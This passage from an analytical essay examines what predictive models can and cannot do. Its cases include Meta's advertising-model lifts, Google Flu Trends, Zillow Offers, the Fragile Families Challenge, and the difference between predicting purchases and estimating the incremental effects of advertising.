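| CTR, adjusted for advertisers' characteristics | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

The main result is the adjusted figure of about two more clicks per 1,000 displays, which accounts for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate, industry, budget and experience. The unadjusted difference is twice as large. It pools all displays, which gives the largest advertisers the most influence, so a few successful ones landing in the AdLlama group by chance could explain why it is larger.

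If AdLlama made no difference, a gap at least as large as the adjusted one would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). AdLlama therefore probably raised click-through rates, but the standard error implies a wide 95% confidence interval for the gain, from about 0.7% to 13%.

The result does not show how AdLlama raised click-through rates. Readers may have found its texts more attractive. But advertisers with AdLlama also ran more versions of each advertisement, while creating about the same number of advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so giving it more versions to choose from could raise click-through rates even if the average text were no better. The comparison group also had an AI writing tool, so the result does not show whether either model writes better than people do.

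Jiang and colleagues call the result "a substantial improvement in an advertiser's return on investment", but they measured neither sales nor profit. They acknowledge in a footnote that CTR is a proxy for the true goal, the conversion rate, and say they used clicks because conversions are too sparse. If 3% of displays lead to a click and one click in 30 leads to a purchase, 100,000 displays produce about 3,000 clicks and 100 purchases. Chance typically moves the number of clicks by about 2% and the number of purchases by about 10%, so a 6.7% gain would be distinguishable from chance in clicks but not in purchases. However, a text that arouses curiosity can attract clicks from people who have no intention of buying.

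### Lifts across Meta's platforms

AdLlama affected one optional tool, but Meta has also published lifts for the models that select advertisements. A lift is the percentage by which a measure is higher under the new version of a model than under the old. Meta reported the largest lifts in July, in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), and repeated them on 28 October in an announcement quoted in Hutchinson's *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (2026).

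| Change | Lift | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaTTE, Meta's two-stage model of users' past actions (Xiong and colleagues) | Conversions +4.3% on Facebook Feed and Reels | Existing system, in several A/B tests | Not stated |
| Adaptive Ranking Model (Meta) | Conversions +3% and CTR +5% on Instagram, "for targeted users" | Not stated | Since launch in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Sequence models and "broader model innovations" (Meta, August 2026) | Conversions +6% on Instagram and +3% on Facebook; ad clicks +3.5% on Facebook | Not stated | Cumulative, with no starting date |
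| Models of users' interests, combined with the large advertising model GEM (Meta) | Ad clicks +8.3% and conversions +15.7% on Facebook | Not stated | Second quarter of 2026 |

Adding these lifts together would count some gains twice. PPC Land reports that a new sequence-learning design for GEM raised Facebook ad clicks by 3.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025, which is probably the gain Meta included in its August total. The figures are also hard to reconcile. LLaTTE alone raised conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3%, but the cumulative lift for Facebook, to which LLaTTE contributed, is only 3%. The smaller figure may cover more of Facebook or a different set of conversions.

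The Adaptive Ranking Model matches the size of the model to each request, so Meta can use a very large model without slowing the app down. Meta does not define the "targeted users" in its figures. If they are only some of Instagram's users, the lift across the whole app is smaller. PPC Land reports a separate 1.6% lift in conversion rates from early 2026, when Meta extended the model to offsite conversions, such as purchases on an advertiser's own website.

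The 8.3% and 15.7% increases could reflect changes Meta made during the second quarter or improvements that built up over a longer time. If both figures cover the same advertisements, conversions per click rose by about 7%, since 1.157 divided by 1.083 is 1.068. In that case, the system was finding people more likely to buy as well as to click.

A lift also doesn't measure the total value of prediction, because the older version was already a predictive model. The boot shop gained 60% by moving from one advertisement for everyone to the better advertisement for each visitor. Meta made that kind of change long ago, and its recent lifts are further gains. Measuring the total value would require comparing the current model with random or very crude selection.

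### How a platform counts conversions

A platform has to decide which purchases to credit to an advertisement. It might count only those made within a day of a click, allow a week, or include people who saw the advertisement without clicking. The choice can change the lift as well as the total, as these invented figures for the boot shop show:

| Purchases counted | Old model | New model | Lift |
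|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day of a click | 20 | 24 | 20% |
| Within a week of a click | 35 | 36 | 3% |
| Within a week of a click or a view | 60 | 60 | 0% |

In this case, the new model mostly brings forward purchases or attracts clicks from people who would have bought after only seeing the advertisement. Meta announces its percentage lifts without stating the counting rule. No counting rule can establish that the advertisement caused a purchase.

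Even a randomised test can overstate the gain from a new model when both groups of users draw on the same advertisers' budgets. Suppose a boot shop spends $1,000 a day on ads and each conversion costs $10, so it gets 100 conversions a day. During the test, the new model serves ads to half of the users and the old model serves the rest. The new model finds suitable users sooner, so it spends $600 and leaves $400 for the old one. It gets 60 conversions and the old model gets 40, an apparent lift of 50%, but the shop still gets 100 in total. A platform can avoid this by giving each group its own share of every budget.

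### From lifts to revenue

Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives Meta's advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $63.06 billion, up from $50.08 billion a year earlier. At that scale, a change that raised revenue by 1% would bring in about $630 million a quarter.

According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher. Together, these increases account for the 26% growth in advertising revenue, apart from rounding (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). Meta credited AI with helping engagement and advertising revenue but did not say how much of the increase came from it.

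Other things changed at the same time. The number of people using Meta's apps each day rose by 3%, so the average user saw roughly 7% more advertisements. In the second quarter, displays rose by 14% and prices by 12%. Meta attributed the additional displays to more users, more engagement and adjustments to the number of advertisements it shows. It attributed the higher prices to better advertising performance, a stronger economy than a year earlier and favourable exchange rates. Better ranking can contribute to engagement and advertising performance, but not to exchange rates.

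LLaTTE is the one case where Meta's researchers put a dollar value on a lift. Xiong and colleagues value its 4.3% rise in conversions at "hundreds of millions of dollars in annual revenue". Meta's advertising revenue was at an annual rate of about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so even $900 million would have been less than 0.5% of it. Revenue may have risen by a smaller percentage than conversions for two reasons. Facebook Feed and Reels are only part of Meta's business, which explains some of the difference. Fixed advertising budgets may explain more, because when the system finds these advertisers more buyers, they get more conversions for the same money, and Meta's revenue rises only if they decide to spend more.

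Meta (2026) also reported that total costs rose by 68% in the third quarter and operating income fell by 37%. Much of this came from a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. According to Xinhua, operating income would have been $22.88 billion without the charge, 11% more than a year earlier, though revenue grew much faster. Meta's spending on data centres also supports its chatbots and other AI products, so it isn't possible to tell from these accounts whether the advertising models earn more than they cost.

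### What advertisers gain

Better predictions can raise the price of advertising as well as its results. In the earlier auction example, the winner paid $0.80 per click to beat a $2.00 bid with a predicted CTR of 1%. Suppose a new model finds people better suited to the losing advertisement, raising its predicted CTR to 1.2%. The winner must now match a display value of $0.024 instead of $0.020, so it pays $0.96 per click. The winner's own CTR hasn't changed, and the platform receives the extra $0.16 per click.

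Meta's second-quarter figures allow a rough check on how much of the benefit advertisers keep. If conversions per display rose by 15.7% and the price per display rose by 12%, the cost of a conversion fell by only about 3%. But the price increase is a global average over a year, while the conversion lift applies to Facebook and has no stated baseline. If we instead use the cumulative Facebook lift of 3% from August, the cost of a conversion rose by about 9%. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the average advertiser now pays more or less for a sale. Profit also depends on the margin on each sale and on how many buyers would have bought without the ad.

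Meta has also published comparisons that are weaker than an A/B test. EconoTimes reports that advertisers who followed the recommendations of Meta's AI business assistant spent 9% more than similar businesses that did not, and got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion. Businesses that take advice on advertising may already be growing faster, and matching them with similar businesses can't rule that out. The figures also seem inconsistent, because spending 9% more for 5% more conversions would make each conversion nearly 4% more expensive, unless part of the extra money went to advertisements with other goals.

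### A gain outside advertising

Meta uses similar methods to rank ordinary posts and videos, where it sells nothing directly and measures engagement instead. In the second quarter of 2026, it released what it called its largest single improvement yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. The new model runs faster and uses more of each person's history. Meta says the model raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%, or about one extra session for every 670, with particularly strong gains in time spent and in how often people shared videos.

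Over the preceding year, time spent on Instagram grew by at least 10%, and Meta attributes most of this to better recommendations. The two figures are compatible if many small releases add up, or if better ranking lengthens visits more than it increases their number. But the growth figure compares two years, so it also includes the effects of new users and new features. Neither figure measures whether people benefited from the extra time.

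On the same call, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that language models let the recommendation systems understand what a post is about "and why it is compelling". The finance chief, Susan Li, described a more modest process, in which a language model labels every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram with features such as its topic and tone, which other programs can use for ranking. Like the content features in LLaTTE, these labels describe a post but don't explain its appeal.

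## Under what conditions does prediction without theory fail?

Advertising is one of the easiest settings for a predictive model. Meta's models train on billions of recorded displays, and users who click usually do so within seconds. Errors cost little. In the earlier auction example, the platform lost half a cent by badly underestimating a click-through rate. Engineers retrain the models continuously and run an A/B test before a new version replaces the old one.

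According to Rushton, in *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht has a similar list of conditions under which machine learning recognises patterns well: people expect a rule that is stable over time, nobody can write that rule as an ordinary program, data and computing power are plentiful, and errors do little harm. Predicting a protein's shape meets all of these conditions. Advertising arguably fails the stability condition, because tastes change, but fast feedback makes up for it. Suppose returning customers' click-through rate on the boot shop's price advertisement falls from 5% to 4%. If the shop shows them the advertisement 9,000 times a day, the standard error after one day is about 0.2 percentage points, so the next day's model can reflect the drop.

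### Google Flu Trends

Models often fail when new data stop resembling the data they were fitted to, a change known as distribution shift. The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure about two weeks late, and Google wanted an earlier estimate.

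Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept 45 terms that matched well. The flu record was short and one winter looks much like another, so any term that becomes popular in winter will match the flu figures, even if it has nothing to do with flu. The engineers found searches about high school basketball among the matches and removed them by hand. This took a little theory, because they couldn't tell from the data alone that basketball was irrelevant.

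Google Flu Trends used search terms that tracked winter, which did no harm while flu came in winter. In 2009 the H1N1 strain caused a pandemic outside the usual season, and the model missed it completely. Google revised the model that year and then changed little until October 2013. From August 2011 to September 2013 the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They exceeded the CDC's figure by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and reached more than double it the following winter.

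Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of that last error than alarming news coverage. The usual explanation is that the coverage led healthy people to search for flu, but the estimates had been too high for well over a year by then, and the model hadn't made such errors during earlier flu scares. By June 2011 Google was suggesting additional searches to its users, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both features could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders can't test this directly.

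A much simpler forecast, based only on old CDC reports and the time of year, had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data contained information that the CDC reports lacked. Google could also have recalibrated the model whenever a new CDC report came out, much as an advertising platform retrains on new clicks. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities*, wrote that the problems with Google Flu Trends are not inherent to big data.

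### When a theory transfers better

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models with a theory of behaviour predict better in a new setting than models without one. It used people's valuations of simple gambles. Participants stated the certain amount of money they considered as good as the gamble. For example, someone might value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group.

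Two of the models were economic theories. In expected utility theory, people weigh the value of each prize by its probability, and an extra dollar usually matters less to them the more they have. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people treating losses differently from gains and distorting probabilities. The version tested has four adjustable parameters. The other two, a random forest and kernel regression, use patterns in the answers without any account of how people judge risk.

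When Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to some of a group's answers and tested them on other answers from the same group, the pattern-finding models beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though by a small margin. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

They then fitted each model to one group and used it, unchanged, to predict the answers of another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided the result by the best error available for the new group:

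normalised transfer error = error of the transferred model / lowest error of any model fitted to the new group itself

A score of 1 means that the model predicted no worse after being moved. With the best and worst 5% of results left out, prospect theory's scores ranged from 1.02 to 2.62, and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. At its best, the random forest transferred as well as prospect theory, but its bad results were much worse. If another group comes from the same process as the first 44, each range has at least an 81% chance of containing that model's score for the new group.

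Andrews and colleagues found that learning quirks of one group that don't hold in another doesn't fully explain why flexible models fail. One of the 14 papers had studied 30 groups around the world, 29 of which had valued the same 27 gambles. When models were transferred among these groups, the errors of the theories and the flexible models were nearly indistinguishable. The theories had an advantage only when the gambles changed as well as the people.

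A simplified version of their own example shows why. Suppose the only training data are from people who value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree learns to predict $3 for everything. An expected utility model that values a prize of z dollars at zᵃ has to satisfy

0.5 × 10ᵃ = 3ᵃ

which gives a ≈ 0.58. If a second group values the same gamble at $4, both models predict $3 and miss by a dollar. Now take a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the gamble can't pay less than $10. The expected utility model predicts the amount c for which

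cᵃ = 0.1 × 20ᵃ + 0.9 × 10ᵃ

which is a little under $11.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as new gambles, and model shift is a change in how people respond to the same inputs. In the boot shop, it would be covariate shift if tablet users began to visit, and model shift if returning customers became less interested. A theory helps with covariate shift if it correctly describes something that stays the same across the old and new inputs, but it doesn't help in the same way with model shift.

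The range of the training data also matters. In three of the groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when they were trained on one of the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap, which suggests that a theory would be less necessary with more varied data.

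Andrews and colleagues tested only two older, much smaller methods, whereas today's largest models train on far more varied data. A newer study, *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment*, shows that language models can extract useful predictions from people's essays. But all the participants were born in Britain in 1958, and the study says its results may not hold for today's pupils. It is therefore evidence of accuracy within one setting, and whether larger models narrow the transfer gap remains an open question.

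### Zillow Offers

The property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars in a business where errors were expensive and feedback was slow. For three and a half years, its Zillow Offers service bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. Fortune (2021) reports that the plan depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow had used historical data and simulations to check that it could do this.

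Zillow Group (2021) announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of the company's jobs. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. Its target had been to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on its homes. On its earnings call, the company said it had made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

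Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought. Zillow's division that sells advertising and other services to property professionals made $130 million before tax in the same quarter.

Buying more homes does not protect a company from an error that all its price forecasts share. Suppose each forecast is off by 5% in a random direction, independently of the others. Over the 6,648 homes that Zillow added to its stock that quarter, the average error would be about 0.06%. But if the whole market ends up 5% below the forecast, the average error is 5% however many homes the company owns. An advertising platform makes billions of predictions a day, so it benefits far more from the averaging of independent errors.

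Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the company's losses on unpredictable house prices, which the pandemic had first frozen and then pushed up at an unprecedented rate. He said it would be naive to assume that such shocks would not recur. But Zillow had also overestimated how fast it could expand, and a shortage of renovation workers delayed sales, which gave prices more time to move. Fortune points to the short holding period itself, since the average US homeowner stays for more than ten years and each purchase and sale involves a lot of friction.

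Sellers' choices may have made things worse. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000, and a model values one at $320,000 and the other at $280,000. If the owners know what their homes are worth, only the first will sell, so the company overpays by $20,000 even though the model's average error is zero. Testing the model on past sales between other people would not reveal this.

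Zillow did not publish how much each problem contributed. The case is weak evidence that a theory would have helped, because even a model with a sound theory of house prices would have needed a forecast of the pandemic and its effects.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Even a detailed record of someone's past predicts some outcomes poorly. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the largest organised attempt to predict such outcomes for American families. The data came from a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000, and their families, for 15 years. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family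 had been evicted, its material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The teams could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The organisers scored each model by

R² = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from always predicting the training average)

so a perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by about 2.5%.

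A benchmark with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used ordinary linear or logistic regression on the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, along with an earlier measurement of the outcome or a closely related measure. *Scepticism about Big Data's Predictive Power about Human Behaviour* (2021) reports a similar pattern in dozens of data sets, where complex algorithms were not consistently more accurate than simple rules.

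The six scores are not fully comparable. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that R² is hard to compare between common and rare events, and 23% of the training families had a carer in job training while only 6% had been evicted. This doesn't make the models look better, since the benchmark predicted the same outcomes and scored nearly as well as the best of them.

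Some teams built their models on earlier research, but that did not make their predictions accurate either. The different methods produced predictions that were closer to one another than to the true outcomes. Researchers had already published more than 750 articles using the same data. Salganik and colleagues suggest that social scientists may understand these lives less well than they thought, that prediction may be a poor test of understanding, or that existing theories are correct but don't explain why lives are so hard to predict.

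Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* by interviewing 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades were far from the best model's predictions. They divide the error into irreducible error, the noise in Shmueli's formula, and learning error, the bias and variance combined. Irreducible error arises because people with identical recorded data have different outcomes.

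One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had spent that term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. In other cases the survey missed information that already existed. An elderly neighbour used to get a girl called Lola ready for school every morning, and Lola's grades were much better than predicted. The survey asked another girl, Hennessey, how close she felt to her mother, but the lowest answer available was "not very close", which could not convey that the two physically fought.

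Adding variables like these would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. If each variable can act alone or in combination with one other, even 1,000 variables have 500,500 possible effects, and the training data included recorded grades for only 2,121 children. Adding more families to the data would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged.

For this reason, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the Challenge does not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable. Larger data sets with more informative variables might allow better predictions of some of them. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, tested this idea in the Netherlands with a detailed survey and records on the entire population. More than 150 people submitted over 70 models, some using the latest methods, to predict who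 would have a child within three years. Accuracy was modest, even after allowing for the role of chance in conception and pregnancy. Models using the survey did slightly better than those using the much larger register, so a shortage of cases is unlikely to be the main problem.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extends the finding well beyond six outcomes. Outcomes across many areas of life were hard to predict, and machine learning again did little better than a simple procedure.

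An advertising platform can profit from being right slightly more often over an enormous number of decisions that each cost little, even if its models are not much better at predicting individuals.

### Decisions about individuals

Courts, employers and welfare agencies use predictions to make decisions that can change a person's life. The computer scientists Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan call this practice predictive optimisation and oppose it. They argue that the outcomes are hard to predict, that the people being judged often differ from those in the training data, and that the quantity a model predicts may not be what the decision-maker cares about. Even an accurate forecast may not show which decision would help. They want developers to have to justify such systems before anyone uses them.

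The results of the Fragile Families Challenge suggest roughly how many people a weak model would misjudge. Suppose an agency ranks people with a model that has an R² of 0.05, and that predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves. About 43% of the people it ranks in the bottom half would end up in the top half, compared with 50% if it ranked people at random. With an R² of 0.2, the figure would be about 35%.

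Whether 43% is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht makes this point in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*. He argues that people also make biased and inconsistent judgements, and that decades of research show fixed rules usually do better. Job candidates can game an automated interview by putting books in the background, but they can also wear fake glasses to impress a human interviewer. Biases may be easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. One US healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of need. Researchers who found the problem were able to reformulate the algorithm and remove most of the bias.

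Some evidence for this reply comes from criminal justice. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could reduce the number of people held before trial by 40% without increasing crime. That figure is a projection from past cases, in which nobody could observe what the people in jail would have done if released.

Inzlicht's argument supports simple rules at least as much as complex models. His example of a good algorithm is a weighted score for university applicants that a committee could calculate by hand. He also objects to the book's suggestion of lotteries, but concedes in a footnote that the book would hold them only after an initial selection. He accepts that a lottery can make sense where predictions are very poor, perhaps in awarding research grants. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how accurate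 predictions are in each setting, which an agency can measure. Salganik and colleagues recommend that before adopting a complex model, policymakers compare it with a simple one and with human experts, and ask whether any improvement justifies the work of building, testing and understanding the complex one.

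## Does predicting an outcome show how to change it?

An accurate forecast is enough for some decisions but of little use for others. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two people. One sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The other faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first person needs to know only the chance of rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The second needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and can't learn that from even a perfect forecast.

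The same distinction appears in the calculus of a decision. If the payoff π depends on an action x and an outcome y, then

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y × ∂y/∂x)

The first term is the direct value of the action at a given outcome. An umbrella is worth more in rain than in sunshine, so calculating this term requires a forecast of y. The second term contains ∂y/∂x, the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂y/∂x is zero and only the first term remains. For the rain dance, the first term is zero if we ignore the dancers' fee, because the dance has value only if it brings rain.

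Kleinberg and colleagues' real example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. The researchers fitted a model to 65,395 past patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died between one and 12 months after surgery, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. They estimate that giving those patients' operations to eligible people at average risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also delay surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have survived.

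A forecast is enough here because doctors already know that the operation relieves pain and only need to know how long the patient will live. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, since the surgery itself may have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain, and found that these patients had seen doctors for joint pain about as often as the others.

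A shop that pays per display of an advertisement pays the same whether or not the person buys, and the display is worth the money only if it changes what the person does. Predicting who will buy therefore doesn't by itself show whom to advertise to.

An advertisement's predicted click-through rate is also an estimate of how much displaying it raises the chance of a click, because that chance is zero when the advertisement isn't displayed. A platform that earns money per click can therefore do well with prediction alone. Prediction isn't enough for an advertiser who wants sales, because people also buy products without seeing advertisements for them.

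### Credited sales and extra sales

The incremental effect of an advertisement is the difference it makes to a person's chance of buying:

incremental effect = P(purchase with the advertisement) − P(purchase without it)

Suppose the boot shop can afford 10,000 displays, one per person, and has to choose between regular customers (group A) and people who barely know the shop (group B).

| | Buy without the ad | Buy with the ad | Sales credited to the ad | Extra sales |
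|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10.5% | 1,050 | 50 |
| Group B | 2% | 4% | 400 | 200 |

A model that predicts purchases is used to choose whom to advertise to. It ranks group A first and correctly forecasts 1,050 sales, but 1,000 of those people would have bought anyway, so the advertising adds only 50 sales. Advertising to group B would result in 400 sales, 200 of which would not have happened otherwise.

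If the displays cost $1,000 for each group, a sale appears to cost $0.95 in group A and $2.50 in group B, but an extra sale costs $20 in group A and $5 in group B. With a profit of $10 per pair of boots before advertising costs, the shop loses $500 by advertising to group A and gains $1,000 by advertising to group B. A more accurate model of purchases wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the current model's two predictions are already exactly right.

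### Search advertising at eBay

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments that measured what eBay gained from the advertisements it bought on search engines. People who click on such advertisements are often about to buy something, so clicks and sales rise and fall together even if the advertisements have no effect. The returns measured in the experiments were a fraction of non-experimental estimates.

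Advertisements on searches for eBay's own brand had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine already intends to visit the site and will usually find a free link to it among the ordinary results. If that person clicks the advertisement instead, eBay pays for a visit it would have had for free.

On other searches, the advertisements did increase purchases by new and infrequent users. But eBay spent most of the money on frequent users, who, like group A, would have bought just as much without the advertisements, and the average return was negative. A little-known shop has fewer such customers, so its search advertising might well do better.

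### Estimating effects without an experiment

Many advertisers don't run experiments, partly because a control group means withholding advertisements from possible customers. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether enough data about each person would make experiments unnecessary, using 663 randomised trials that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median trial lasted 30 days and covered more than seven million people.

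In these trials, Facebook randomly assigns each person in the target audience to a test group or a control group. The advertisement competes in auctions for both groups. When it wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook removes it and shows the runner-up instead. People in the control group therefore see what they would have seen without the campaign. The lift from such a trial compares an advertisement with no advertisement, unlike the lifts that Meta announces for its ranking models.

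Gordon and colleagues then ignored the control groups and tried to estimate the same lifts from the test groups alone. In the median trial, 77% of the test group saw the advertisement, so they could be compared with the 23% who did not. But people who see more advertisements also tend to be more active online, and Facebook chose them partly because its models predicted that they would convert. They would probably buy more than the other 23% even if the advertisement had no effect.

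To correct for this, the researchers used more than 5,000 facts about each person, including interests, past conversions and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the person was to convert. They tried two methods:

- Matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the advertisement, sorts people into 100 bands by that chance, and compares those who saw it with those who didn't within each band.
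- Double machine learning fits one model to predict who sees the advertisement and another to predict who converts. It then tests whether the variation that the first model can't explain is related to the variation that the second can't explain.

Neither method came close to the trials, as the median lifts show:

| Type of conversion | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
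| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The models predicted conversions fairly well. Given one person who converted and one who didn't, a typical model ranked them correctly 79% of the time. But Gordon and colleagues found that better predictions of conversions did not consistently produce better estimates of the advertisement's effect. The estimates were also worse for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, who resemble group A.

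Both methods usually improved on a plain comparison of people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't. Gordon and colleagues blame the remaining error mostly on missing data. Correcting for how Facebook chose who saw the advertisement would require a record of each auction, including the data the system had on the person at that moment and which other advertisements were competing. Platforms generally don't keep such records, because storing them would be expensive and a randomised trial is cheaper.

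### Customers who are about to leave

Phone companies and other subscription businesses lose money when customers cancel (churn). They used to wait for an unhappy customer to call, then offer a better deal, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. Many now use a model to predict who is likely to cancel and contact those people before they call.

In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) report a large field experiment in which a company tried to reduce churn by recommending cheaper pricing plans to some of its customers. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who received a recommendation left, compared with 6% of those who did not. Dissatisfied customers may stay for years out of inertia, until a message about pricing plans prompts them to consider other companies.

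That experiment measured the average effect of one campaign. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to study which customers a company should approach. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, identifies the companies as a wireless provider and a membership organisation. Because the companies had chosen at random whom to approach, Ascarza could estimate how much being approached changed the chance of leaving for different kinds of customer. Ascarza then ran simulations on the same data to compare choosing customers by their risk of leaving with choosing them by their sensitivity to being approached.

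Targeting customers by their sensitivity to an offer, instead of their risk of leaving, reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*. Targeting the customers most likely to leave sometimes increased churn. The campaigns were simulated using data from randomised experiments on real customers. A company whose high-risk customers left after an offer might conclude that the offer was too small, when the problem was its choice of customers.

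### Why one advertisement beats another

If a test changes both the picture and the headline of an advertisement, it can't show which change mattered, the same problem as with Doctor FootCare's checkout page. Testing every combination of pictures and headlines separates their effects, but it doesn't explain why people prefer the winning picture.

In 2018, the marketing researchers Braun and Schwartz used such a design to help the City of Detroit recruit staff, as they describe in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024). They wrote 12 advertisements by combining three jobs, two headlines (one about serving the community, one about advancing a career) and two styles of text (one more emotional, one more rational). They added two advertisements for local charities as placebos. The city also wanted to use the lessons elsewhere, including on posters and at job fairs.

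During the test, Facebook randomly assigned people to the advertisement they could see, but its delivery system then selected which of them actually saw it. The system still looked for the people to whom each advertisement was most relevant, so different versions reached different kinds of people. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

The 14 advertisements reached 96,150 people, 50.2% of them women. The share of women was 52.2% for the advertisements for a domestic violence officer, 47.4% for those for a patrol officer, and 57.0% for a charity advertisement that showed children in a classroom. These gaps are modest, and the researchers could have corrected for sex by reweighting the results. But Facebook's system also selects people by many characteristics that it doesn't report to advertisers.

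Divergent delivery can make the worse advertisement win. Suppose the boot shop tests its snow and price advertisements, and the platform shows each one to the people most likely to click on it. Hikers click on snow, and bargain hunters click on prices. The shop counts purchases, with these invented results:

| | Hikers who buy | Bargain hunters who buy | Share of displays to hikers | Overall purchase rate |
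|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow advertisement | 5% | 1% | 80% | 4.2% |
| Price advertisement | 6% | 2% | 20% | 2.8% |

The price advertisement sells better to both hikers and bargain hunters, but the snow advertisement wins the test because it reaches more hikers. If each advertisement went equally to both groups, the price advertisement would win by 4% to 3%. The shop can't tell this from its results, because the platform doesn't report who is a hiker.

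Adding a control group for each advertisement doesn't solve the problem. The shop would then learn how much each advertisement affects the people who see it, but it would still be comparing effects on different people.

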